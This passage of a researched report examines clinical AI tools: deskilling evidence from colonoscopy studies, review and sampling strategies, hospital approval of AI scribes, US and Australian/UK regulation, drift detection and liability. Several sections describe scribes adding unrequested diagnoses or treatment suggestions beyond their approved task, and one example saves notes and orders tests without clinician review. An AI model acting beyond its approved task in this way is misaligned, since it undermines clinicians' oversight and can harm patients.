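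The results on serious lesions are mixed. In an observational study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists found invasive cancers in 0.7% of the group examined with AI and 1.8% of the group examined without it, which looks alarming. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers respond that the numbers were small (16 cancers and 31) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. Lesions that size are hard to miss with or without software, so they think the patients in the two groups probably differed. This is plausible, but the size of the cancers that doctors found doesn't show whether they missed others.

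However, randomised evidence suggests that AI helps doctors find serious lesions. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 22 studies with more than 19,000 patients reported on advanced growths and cancers. Doctors found them in 12.7% of patients when using AI and 11.5% when not using it. The software may still distract endoscopists from some serious lesions, but not enough to cancel out its benefit.

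However, advanced growths are similar to what a polyp detector looks for, and these results don't cover unrelated findings such as inflammation. They may not apply to stroke alarms either. Unlike polyp software, which marks the image while the doctor is searching it, a stroke alarm leaves the radiologist's images unchanged.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Supervising a narrow tool takes the skill that the tool replaces, but clinicians who use the tool every day may get less practice at the task. The best-known evidence for this concern is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced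 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent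 withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The patients also differed, but not every difference helps explain the drop. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The same centres had achieved 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, the later rate should have been higher than that. Either the software gave little help, or something was lowering detection in every examination, in which case loss of skill accounts for less of the drop.

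Van de Sande and colleagues accept that detection without AI fell but don't see it as a reason to abandon the software. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule periods with the software off so that doctors keep their skills. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. They add that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, the comparison groups in earlier AI trials may have performed below their normal level, so the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit.

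### Evidence against a lasting loss

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

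| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss is possible, but one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69, seems unlikely. The less experienced group's result is harder to interpret because they were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

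The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off after the software is removed. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its software, but it is less reassuring about supervision, because the person supervising a tool is normally still using it, as the Polish doctors were.

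Other studies have found no harm. In Okumura's study, endoscopists used AI for some procedures over three years, and their detection without it did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on later quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but it covered only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak, and reduced vigilance while using the tool seems the more realistic concern.

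### Checking everything, a sample or the escalated cases

Hospitals don't have to check every output. They can check a sample afterwards, or only the cases that the tool escalates.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches a third of the errors she sees, as in the message simulation, that sampled review covers 5% of outputs, and that the tool escalates 10% of its cases, which include half of the errors. On average, the results would be:

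| | Pre-release review | Sampled review | Escalated cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer sees | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Can she stop the error before it takes effect? | Yes | No | Yes |

Pre-release review catches the most errors here, but it still lets almost seven of the ten through. At one minute per output it would take nearly 17 hours, and a reviewer with less time would probably catch fewer. The assumed catch rate may also be too high, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were flawed, and reviewers who see one error in 100 outputs may be less alert. Reviewers also face social pressure to agree with the software. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, told the Science Media Centre that experts might find it less risky to agree than to overrule it and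 have to defend a mistake.

Sampled review comes too late to protect the patients in the sample. It is meant to estimate the error rate and reveal changes, but it does both poorly when errors are rare. A sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing any of the errors, and the reviewer has only about a 15% chance of catching one, so finding none is little reassurance. But a small sample leaves time for better checking. A doctor could work through each case before seeing what the tool did, which would be too slow for all 1,000.

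Reviewing only escalated cases also gives the reviewer more time per case, but the benefit depends on what triggers escalation. If the extra time let her catch more than two-thirds of the errors in the escalated cases, she would stop more errors than by hurrying through all 1,000 outputs. But if the tool escalated only two of its ten errors, she would stop fewer than in the hurried check even if she caught both. Narrow tools have an advantage here because their designers can write more of the triggers in advance, as UpDoc's did. It is much harder to list everything that a general assistant should escalate.

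Software can also choose which cases people review. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers at two hospitals used AI to compare 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed. The AI flagged 5,289 disagreements. An external radiologist judged that 47 of them involved clinically relevant missed findings, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, mostly lung nodules. That is one confirmed miss for every 151 flagged X-rays, compared with one for about every 717 X-rays if reviewers had found the same 35 by checking at random.

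The AI made the search almost five times more efficient, but the count excludes anything that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The external radiologist also had to dismiss more than 99% of the flags to find the few that mattered, so another person now had the problem of staying alert for rare errors.

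## How hospitals approve a task and how use spreads beyond it

A device's intended use limits what its maker may sell it for, but hospitals decide what the tool does on their wards. They can approve a narrower task than the maker allows, and they must also decide whether to approve tools that no device regulator has reviewed. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, often have had no such review. They are also the most common AI tools in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of hospitals used them in 2025.

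### A scribe's route into an NHS hospital

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) is a letter to hospital leaders from NHS England and the UK device regulator. It lists what a board should have in place when staff use an AI scribe. Hospitals decide much of the detail themselves.

Suppose a cardiology clinic requests an AI scribe. NHS England expects the hospital to understand the product's intended purpose and capabilities, particularly any beyond transcribing and summarising. A written statement of use might specify that the scribe drafts a summary of an adult outpatient appointment, that the clinician edits and approves the draft, and that the scribe may not suggest diagnoses or order tests. If the statement lists only "clinical documentation", it will be hard to argue later that a suggested diagnosis was outside the task.

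The hospital then checks the supplier's paperwork. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes a national registry that holds evidence from each supplier. Suppliers certify themselves, so a listing doesn't replace the hospital's own checks. According to SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, providers must also complete a clinical safety risk assessment and a data protection assessment before deploying a scribe.

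The clinic could test how well the scribe works for its own patients. It could record 100 consultations with consent, including some with interpreters or a lot of background noise, and have doctors compare each draft with the recording.

Predictive tools can go through a less intrusive test. Staff at Duke Health in North Carolina described their process in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (2022). Duke registers each model, runs it on current patients without showing clinicians the output, and then evaluates its effect on care before putting it into general use. Duke was managing 52 models this way at the time.

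A committee usually decides whether to approve a task. NHS England asks for clear lines of accountability, which can be hard to achieve when several groups share responsibility. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US health IT office, reports that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI had more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four groups. More groups bring more expertise, but each may assume that another has evaluated the tool.

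If the committee approves the scribe, the hospital can limit access by role. It might give accounts only to cardiologists who have completed the training, and let the scribe save a draft but not sign a note or place an order. These restrictions on the scribe are firmer than the statement of use because they apply even when the model attempts something outside its approved task. The hospital also needs an inventory entry with the software version, the approved task and patients, the person responsible and the date of the next review. Without this entry, the hospital may not know which clinics an update affects.

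Once the scribe is in use, NHS England expects the hospital to monitor risks and benefits, have a clear process for reporting incidents, and review any change in function that could alter the product's regulatory status. The contract should give the hospital rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones." This is sensible because a new model can change the content of the notes without any visible change to the interface.

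NHS England's list has no separate item for withdrawing a tool. A hospital can easily close the accounts, but a clinic that has shortened its appointments or let its typists go because of the scribe will struggle without it. A hospital should probably plan how to stop using the tool before adopting it.

### Model cards and the rule that required them

A committee can't compare a clinic's request with the developer's tests unless the developer discloses them. The developer can do so in a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, data and limits.

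In December 2023 the US government introduced a similar requirement for predictive tools in the electronic health record systems it certifies. These systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2023). Developers had to supply "source attributes", which the California Attorney General (2026) compares to a nutrition label in a letter. They included the tool's intended use, its target patients and users, its known risks, its training data and how the developer had validated it externally. Healthcare Dive also lists inappropriate uses and how the tool is maintained and updated.

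*ONC HTI-1*, an unofficial guide for academic medical centres, identifies 31 attributes and requires them when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. A document containing these attributes gives a committee most of the task boundary in one place. A hospital that builds its own tool has to write this document itself.

In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a rule that removes this requirement from 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that developers no longer have to support source attributes, let users see or modify them, or follow the risk management requirements for predictive tools.

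ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers, who had told the agency that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Low engagement is a good reason not to show busy doctors a long form, but a weaker reason not to produce the form at all, since a hospital committee could read it once on behalf of hundreds of doctors.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to do more vetting themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

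Developers can still publish model cards, and hospitals can still demand them. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, because much of what certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on a model card, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

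Voluntary guidance fills part of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. Certification could show that a hospital has a process for approving tools, but it would not guarantee that the approved tools work well.

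### How many hospitals test tools locally

The best-known figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. ONC's brief covers that survey and the next one, and separates hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only a few.

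| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, in at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Performance after introduction, in all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Performance after introduction, in at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

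Nong's figures are close to ONC's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the 56% of hospitals that Nong didn't count as testing for bias probably include some that tested some of their models. The improvement from 2023 to 2024 came almost entirely from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more of them.

The answers may not be fully reliable. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, though ONC weighted the results to account for nonresponse. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, yet 15% of respondents didn't know whether the hospital had evaluated accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had evaluated bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question was about evaluation using the hospital's or health system's own data, so relying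 on the vendor's results would not count. But a hospital that checked 50 cases could give the same answer as one that checked 5,000.

Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has claimed that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use (quoted in Handler, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*). Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the 79% of hospitals that report monitoring at least some of their models. Both could be nearly true if most hospitals track how often staff use a tool or how its scores are distributed, but few check whether its predictions were right or helped patients.

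These figures also cover only predictive AI. In the 2025 survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. Each use needs its own statement, test and monitoring, and this is likely to be hardest for the hospitals with the least money. Nong's study found that better-funded hospitals with their own models were more likely to evaluate them.

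### How note-taking tools began to give advice

A tool can change after a hospital has completed every step of approval, because the vendor can add functions to software that staff already use. AI scribes are the clearest example. The language model that writes a summary can also suggest a diagnosis, so adding that function may take little more than a new button and prompt.

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), raised the problem in July 2025. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Australian college of general practitioners (RACGP), quotes the relevant part of the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers claimed that their AI scribes only summarised notes and therefore weren't medical devices, but users reported that the scribes often proposed diagnoses or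 treatments the clinician hadn't identified. The TGA took this as a sign that the products were medical devices and that companies might be supplying them illegally.

Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* reports that the TGA then reviewed the market, identifying about 100 suppliers, receiving 40 responses to a voluntary survey and concentrating on the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed further information, and two were unlikely to be devices. Many of the products had started as transcription and paperwork tools, and the TGA noted that some suppliers might never have considered device rules.

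Under the TGA's guidelines, a scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis, treatment or investigation, monitors or prioritises patients, or generates its own clinical conclusions. Some decision support doesn't have to go on the national register, but it still has to meet the other device rules. To qualify for this exemption, a scribe can't analyse information from another medical device and must show how it generated its recommendation. These conditions resemble two of the FDA's four criteria.

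In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that the regulator would act against companies whose AI scribes operated as medical devices without approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the problems she listed included scope creep, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions and a lack of monitoring controls. The TGA doesn't plan new legislation. Duffy expected action over the following 12 months, so it is too early to know whether enforcement will change the products.

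Vendors have strong commercial reasons to keep adding functions. Information Age reports that use of AI scribes among Australian GPs rose from 22% in a 2024 survey to 40% by the end of 2025. Heidi, the market leader there, raised US$340 million to expand its transcription tool into an agentic "care partner". Its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, describes a move "from documenting care to helping clinicians act on it". This expansion is legitimate if the company gets any approval it needs, but a clinic that approved a scribe for writing notes would then have software that performs a different task.

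England, by contrast, narrowed a broad device requirement. In a June 2025 letter, NHS England said that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I device status, the lowest risk level, for which makers certify themselves. According to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*, the letter also warned that non-compliant scribes were still in wide use, some as free trials. NHS organisations were not to use them.

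Thirteen months later, the UK device regulator, the MHRA, published guidance under which a scribe that only summarises is not a device. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) works through nine examples, including these:

| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
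| Drafts a discharge letter that includes facts from the patient's record | No |
| Summarises a consultation, with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Saves the note and orders follow-up tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

A scribe mostly counts as a medical device if it produces new information rather than repeating what was said. If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes", the scribe can suggest the matching code without becoming a device, but if it infers diabetes from the drugs being discussed, it is making a diagnosis. A scribe advertised for more ambitious uses is also a device, even if its software is identical to that of a scribe that isn't, because the legal classification depends on intended purpose. The classification therefore doesn't help a supervisor who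 wants to know what the software might do to a patient.

Under MHRA guidance, a disclaimer doesn't exempt a product from being a medical device. In the MHRA's example, a scribe with optional insights is still a device even though its maker warns that the feature is not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and tells makers to use design and other protections first.

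The MHRA is more lenient about unintended outputs, such as a diagnosis that an LLM adds without being asked. It says these outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", although makers must design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. The TGA's 2025 report gave more weight to what users saw the scribes do. In practice the difference may be small, because a company whose scribe suggests diagnoses every day can't easily claim that they are unintended.

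The MHRA (2026) states that the guidance doesn't change the law, but NHS hospitals can now use summarising scribes without the device status that NHS England required in 2025. The regulator hopes this will speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients.

The risk of summarising depends on how well the clinician checks the draft. A summary can affect treatment by leaving something out, and the doctors in the simulation with patient messages missed most of the flawed drafts. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient should do better, but she may do worse if she signs 20 notes together at the end of the day.

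### New purposes, new patients and unapproved tools

Staff can also change a tool's task without the vendor's involvement. The FDA's 2022 letter about stroke alarms concerned uses beyond triage. If a radiology team starts reading scans without an alert last, it is using the alarm to judge that a stroke is unlikely, even though the software and the patients haven't changed. Access controls won't prevent this, because the staff are authorized to use the tool. A clear statement of use and regular reminders may help a little.

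Hospitals can also start using a tool on a different group of patients. Epic, the largest US supplier of health record systems, developed its Deterioration Index before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which hospital patients would become seriously ill. In 2020, hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients. Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 392 COVID-19 admissions in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021). When a patient who deteriorated was compared with one who didn't, the index gave the higher score to the patient who deteriorated in 79% of cases.

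That result is respectable, and hospitals in a pandemic had good reason to try a tool they already owned. But the first hospitals to adopt it had no such figure, and the result could easily have been worse. Hospitals usually gain new patient groups in more ordinary ways, such as opening a children's ward or starting to serve a community that speaks another language.

Staff sometimes bypass the approval process, as Mount Sinai's doctors did with OpenEvidence. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 UK general practitioners, 20% of whom had used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice. Of those who had, 28% used them to suggest possible diagnoses. The survey took place in early 2024, so the share is probably higher now. Some of this use may have been approved, since many GPs run their own practices and can approve a tool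 for themselves.

A hospital that bans general chatbots and approves only narrow tools could end up with less control over the AI its staff use. Staff may turn to chatbots partly because they have too few approved tools. If a hospital approves only a stroke alarm and a summariser, a doctor with a question about drug interactions may type it into a chatbot on her phone, where the hospital has no record of the question or the answer. An approved general assistant with logging would be harder to test than either narrow tool, but it might be safer than the chatbot she already uses.

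### Detecting drift

How easily a hospital notices drift depends on how the use has spread. New patient groups are the easiest to detect automatically. If a tool is for adults, a program can compare each patient's age with the limit and count the exceptions. Limits such as "no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy" are harder to check, because the information may be missing from the record or stored in another hospital's system.

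Logs are much less informative about purpose. They can show that a doctor opened an alert at 10:15 and looked at the preview for 40 seconds, but not whether she used the preview to decide on treatment. To find that out, an auditor would have to watch people work or ask them. Odd patterns in the logs can still be a clue, such as when doctors use a stroke alarm's previews heavily but never open the full scans.

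A hospital can audit an AI scribe by having a reviewer compare its notes with the recordings or transcripts and mark any diagnosis, treatment or test that nobody mentioned. This is easier than deciding whether a diagnosis was correct, because two reviewers can usually agree on whether someone said something. Being able to check for suggestions outside the task is a practical advantage of a narrow task. The same check would be pointless for a general assistant, because almost any clinical suggestion would be part of its task.

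A few hundred notes can be enough for the audit. Suppose an update makes a scribe add its own suggestions to 1% of notes. A random sample of 200 notes has an 87% chance of including at least one affected note, since 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87. If a careful reviewer finds none in 300 notes, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 1%. A clinic that writes 10,000 notes a month could still have up to about 100 affected notes. A hospital that wants to rule out rare suggestions would therefore need a larger sample or software that searches every note.

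The best time for an audit is just after an update, provided the hospital knows there has been one. TGA's *New information on digital scribes* says users need to review software updates that could change how a product functions. The MHRA tells makers to reassess whether their product is a medical device each time they change it, and TGA's *Digital Scribes* says a supplier must apply to have any new medical device function included on the register before supplying it in Australia. Both requirements depend on suppliers recognising that they have added such a function, and some of the companies in the TGA's review apparently had not recognised this.

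An update notice may also leave out the most important change. A supplier that replaces the language model behind its scribe might describe the change only as improved note quality, and might not know how the new model behaves in cardiology clinics. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a fixed set of recorded consultations, run them through each new version and compare the notes with those from the previous version.

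Staff use of unapproved chatbots leaves the least evidence. A hospital can see which websites staff visit on its own computers, but not what they type into their phones on a mobile network. Anonymous surveys are probably the best source of information, especially if staff trust that nobody will punish them for their answers. A supplier may also know more than the hospital does, as OpenEvidence did at Mount Sinai.

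### Updates agreed in advance

Requiring a new approval for every update would catch most vendor-driven drift, but it would also delay improvements. Handler notes that a sepsis-prediction algorithm can be updated weekly. No committee could review every version properly at that pace, and one that tried would soon approve them without much thought.

For medical devices, the FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. When a company submits a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

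The stroke alarm Rapid VO and a2z's scan-reading software both have such plans. They are fairly easy to write for a narrow tool because the right answers stay the same from one version to the next. A company with a general assistant would have to say in advance which of the assistant's many uses an update might affect, and it often wouldn't know.

A plan can also permit some expansion, as UpDoc's does. A hospital that approved the insulin app's original functions might want to review any additions, even though the FDA doesn't need to. A short local test of a new version is still worthwhile, because the FDA's agreement doesn't show that it works on that hospital's scanners or patients.

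Scribes that aren't medical devices have no FDA or MHRA plan for changes, so the hospital has to rely on its contract with the supplier. The two could agree that the supplier only has to notify the hospital of layout changes, that the audit must be repeated when the language model is replaced, and that any function that suggests diagnoses or places orders stays off until the committee approves it. The last condition works only if the supplier can switch the function off for one customer. If it can't, the hospital will have to accept the new function or stop using the scribe.

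## Who is legally responsible when a tool errs

Suppose a software tool examines photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and misses serious damage to one retina. Nobody refers her for treatment, and a year later she has lost most of the sight in that eye. She could sue the clinician, the hospital and the developer, and each of them might blame the other two. Her chances of winning depend heavily on whether the hospital was using the tool for its assigned task and whether anyone checked the result.

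### What the patient has to prove

In the United States, these claims fall mostly under state law, and the details vary. The usual ones are:

| Defendant | Claim | What the patient has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Negligence | A reasonably careful clinician would have acted differently |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | It chose the tool carelessly, trained staff badly or failed to monitor the results |
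| Hospital | Liability for staff | Someone it employs was negligent at work |
| Developer | Product defect | The design was unreasonably unsafe, which in many states means showing that a safer one was feasible |
| Developer | Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a risk and didn't warn about it adequately |

In every case she also has to prove that the mistake caused her injury, which can be the hardest part. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with this kind of damage lose their sight despite prompt treatment, and 50 of every 100 lose it after a year's delay. If prompt treatment never makes anyone worse, 20 of those 50 would have kept their sight without the delay, so the chance that the delay caused this patient's loss is 40%. US courts traditionally require more than 50%. She could therefore lose her case even if all three defendants had been careless, although some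 states would let her claim for the lost chance of a better result.

It is also uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, looked at court cases about software errors and found their signals "somewhat faint". US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. If a court refuses, the patient has to show that the developer was careless, not just that the tool was defective.

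### A missed finding with a clinician's signature

In the first version of the case, the tool marks suspicious areas for an ophthalmologist, who looks at every photograph and signs the report. The tool is meant for patients like this one. It marks nothing, and the ophthalmologist signs the report as normal.

To win against the ophthalmologist, the patient needs an expert witness to testify that a careful colleague would have seen the damage. The software's failure to flag it is a poor excuse, because the ophthalmologist's job was to check the software. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), also places responsibility for the use of AI on the physician. The policy makes recommendations to FSMB's member boards, which license and discipline US doctors. The boards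 can take away a licence but can't award damages. A patient's lawyer could still cite the policy as evidence of what the profession expects.

A jury might decide that the ophthalmologist wasn't negligent if most careful doctors would also have missed the damage, just as most physicians missed the errors in the AI-drafted patient messages. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession didn't routinely test people her age.

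A hospital is legally responsible for the ophthalmologist's negligence if it employs her. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a claim on this basis sometimes fails. The patient could then argue that the hospital itself was negligent. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent procedures and auditing among a hospital's duties. If the hospital scheduled so many reports that the ophthalmologist had 30 seconds for each, the schedule may be better evidence of negligence than anything she did. A hospital's failure to do any testing may also be harder to defend now that most US hospitals with predictive AI report at least some testing.

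The claim against the developer is hard to prove because a single miss doesn't establish a defect. If the developer states that the tool finds 90% of serious cases, the hospital knows it will miss about one in ten. The patient has to show a fault beyond that expected error rate. Suppose the tool missed 50 of the 200 patients with serious damage in the hospital's records. A tool that performed as stated would have missed about 20, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The patient would have strong evidence that the tool performed worse than stated, and she could then ask whether an update or a new camera was the reason.

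A clear task boundary helps a patient who sues over a missed diagnosis, because it defines which patients the tool covers and what counts as a correct answer. A general assistant rarely comes with a stated miss rate for retinal photographs, so she would have no such standard to judge it against. The boundary can also help the developer if the tool does find 90% of cases, because the company can show that it delivered what it promised.

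A failure-to-warn claim may be simpler. If the developer knew that the tool did badly on patients with cataracts and didn't mention it, the patient has to show that she had a cataract and that a warning would have changed what happened. In many states the developer only has to warn the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters. This rule makes less sense when the hospital buys the tool and the doctor never sees the manual than when the doctor chooses and controls the tool.

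Hospitals can estimate some of their liability risk in advance. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) recommends that hospitals base how they introduce and monitor each tool on its liability risk. Slides from the nurses' insurance provider NSO, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, group the factors under the likelihood of an error, the chance that someone catches it, the harm it could do, and the chance that a patient can get compensation. A narrow tool may make errors less likely and easier to catch, but it may also make the hospital more likely to have to compensate a patient, because good logs and a defined task make it easier to prove what went wrong.

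### FDA authorisation and state claims

A developer may also argue that federal law overrides the patient's claim because the FDA has already reviewed the device. This defense is called pre-emption, and whether it succeeds depends partly on how the device reached the market.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, blocks state claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's. Most AI tools, including the stroke alarm Rapid VO and the insulin app UpDoc, instead have clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed patients to bring state claims about a cleared device. FDA clearance therefore usually gives a developer little protection against a claim of defective design, although the developer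 can still cite it as evidence that the design was reasonable.

The law is less settled for devices with De Novo authorisation, the route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. Viz.AI's stroke alarm and the first version of LumineticsCore were both authorised this way. The FDA attaches specific controls to such devices, and a company can argue that these controls should block state claims as premarket approval does. Medical Economics describes *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a court in Louisiana considered that argument. The case didn't directly involve AI, and one trial court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but developers of AI devices have reason to cite the ruling because it favours the manufacturer.

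Pre-emption protects the developer but not the doctor or the hospital. If a court dismissed the claim against the developer, the patient would pursue the doctor and the hospital, who could end up paying for a fault in software they couldn't inspect. A developer whose product never went through device review can't use this defence because there is no FDA decision to rely on, which is one legal disadvantage of selling a general assistant outside device regulation.

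### The same miss outside the task boundary

In the second version, the patient has retinal scars from laser treatment. The tool's instructions exclude treated eyes because nobody tested the tool on them. The clinic uses it anyway, the tool misses the damage, and the ophthalmologist signs the report.

Doctors can generally use a device off-label legally, and doing so isn't negligent in itself, so the patient has to prove that it was unreasonable in this case. The instructions are useful evidence for the patient because they gave the ophthalmologist notice that the result meant little for treated eyes. The ophthalmologist might reply that she read the photographs as carefully as she would have without the tool. If a jury believes her, the off-label use may have made no difference, but it made a large difference if she looked only briefly because the tool flagged nothing.

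The hospital's legal position depends on what it approved and what it could have noticed. If it approved the tool for "diabetic eye screening" without mentioning the exclusion, the patient has a fairly strong claim of negligent deployment. A hospital that included the exclusion in its statement of use has a better defence, but only if it took steps to enforce the exclusion. If the laser treatment was in the hospital's own records, a simple program could have blocked the photographs. A written limit that staff ignored for months, with the evidence in the logs, might be worse for the hospital in court than no written limit.

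The developer will argue that it never offered the tool for scarred eyes. That is often a good argument, but the patient could answer it by showing, for example, that the company's sales staff encouraged the use, or that the company knew clinics were using the tool this way and could easily have made the software reject such photographs. Under product liability law, makers are generally expected to consider foreseeable misuse. An FDA rule protects companies that merely know about off-label use, but it doesn't by itself determine whether a company gave adequate warnings.

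The developer should also have to show that the exclusion was relevant to the missed damage. The exclusion matters a lot if scars confused the software. But if a faulty update made the software miss damage in everyone, the clinic's mistake wouldn't explain the injury.

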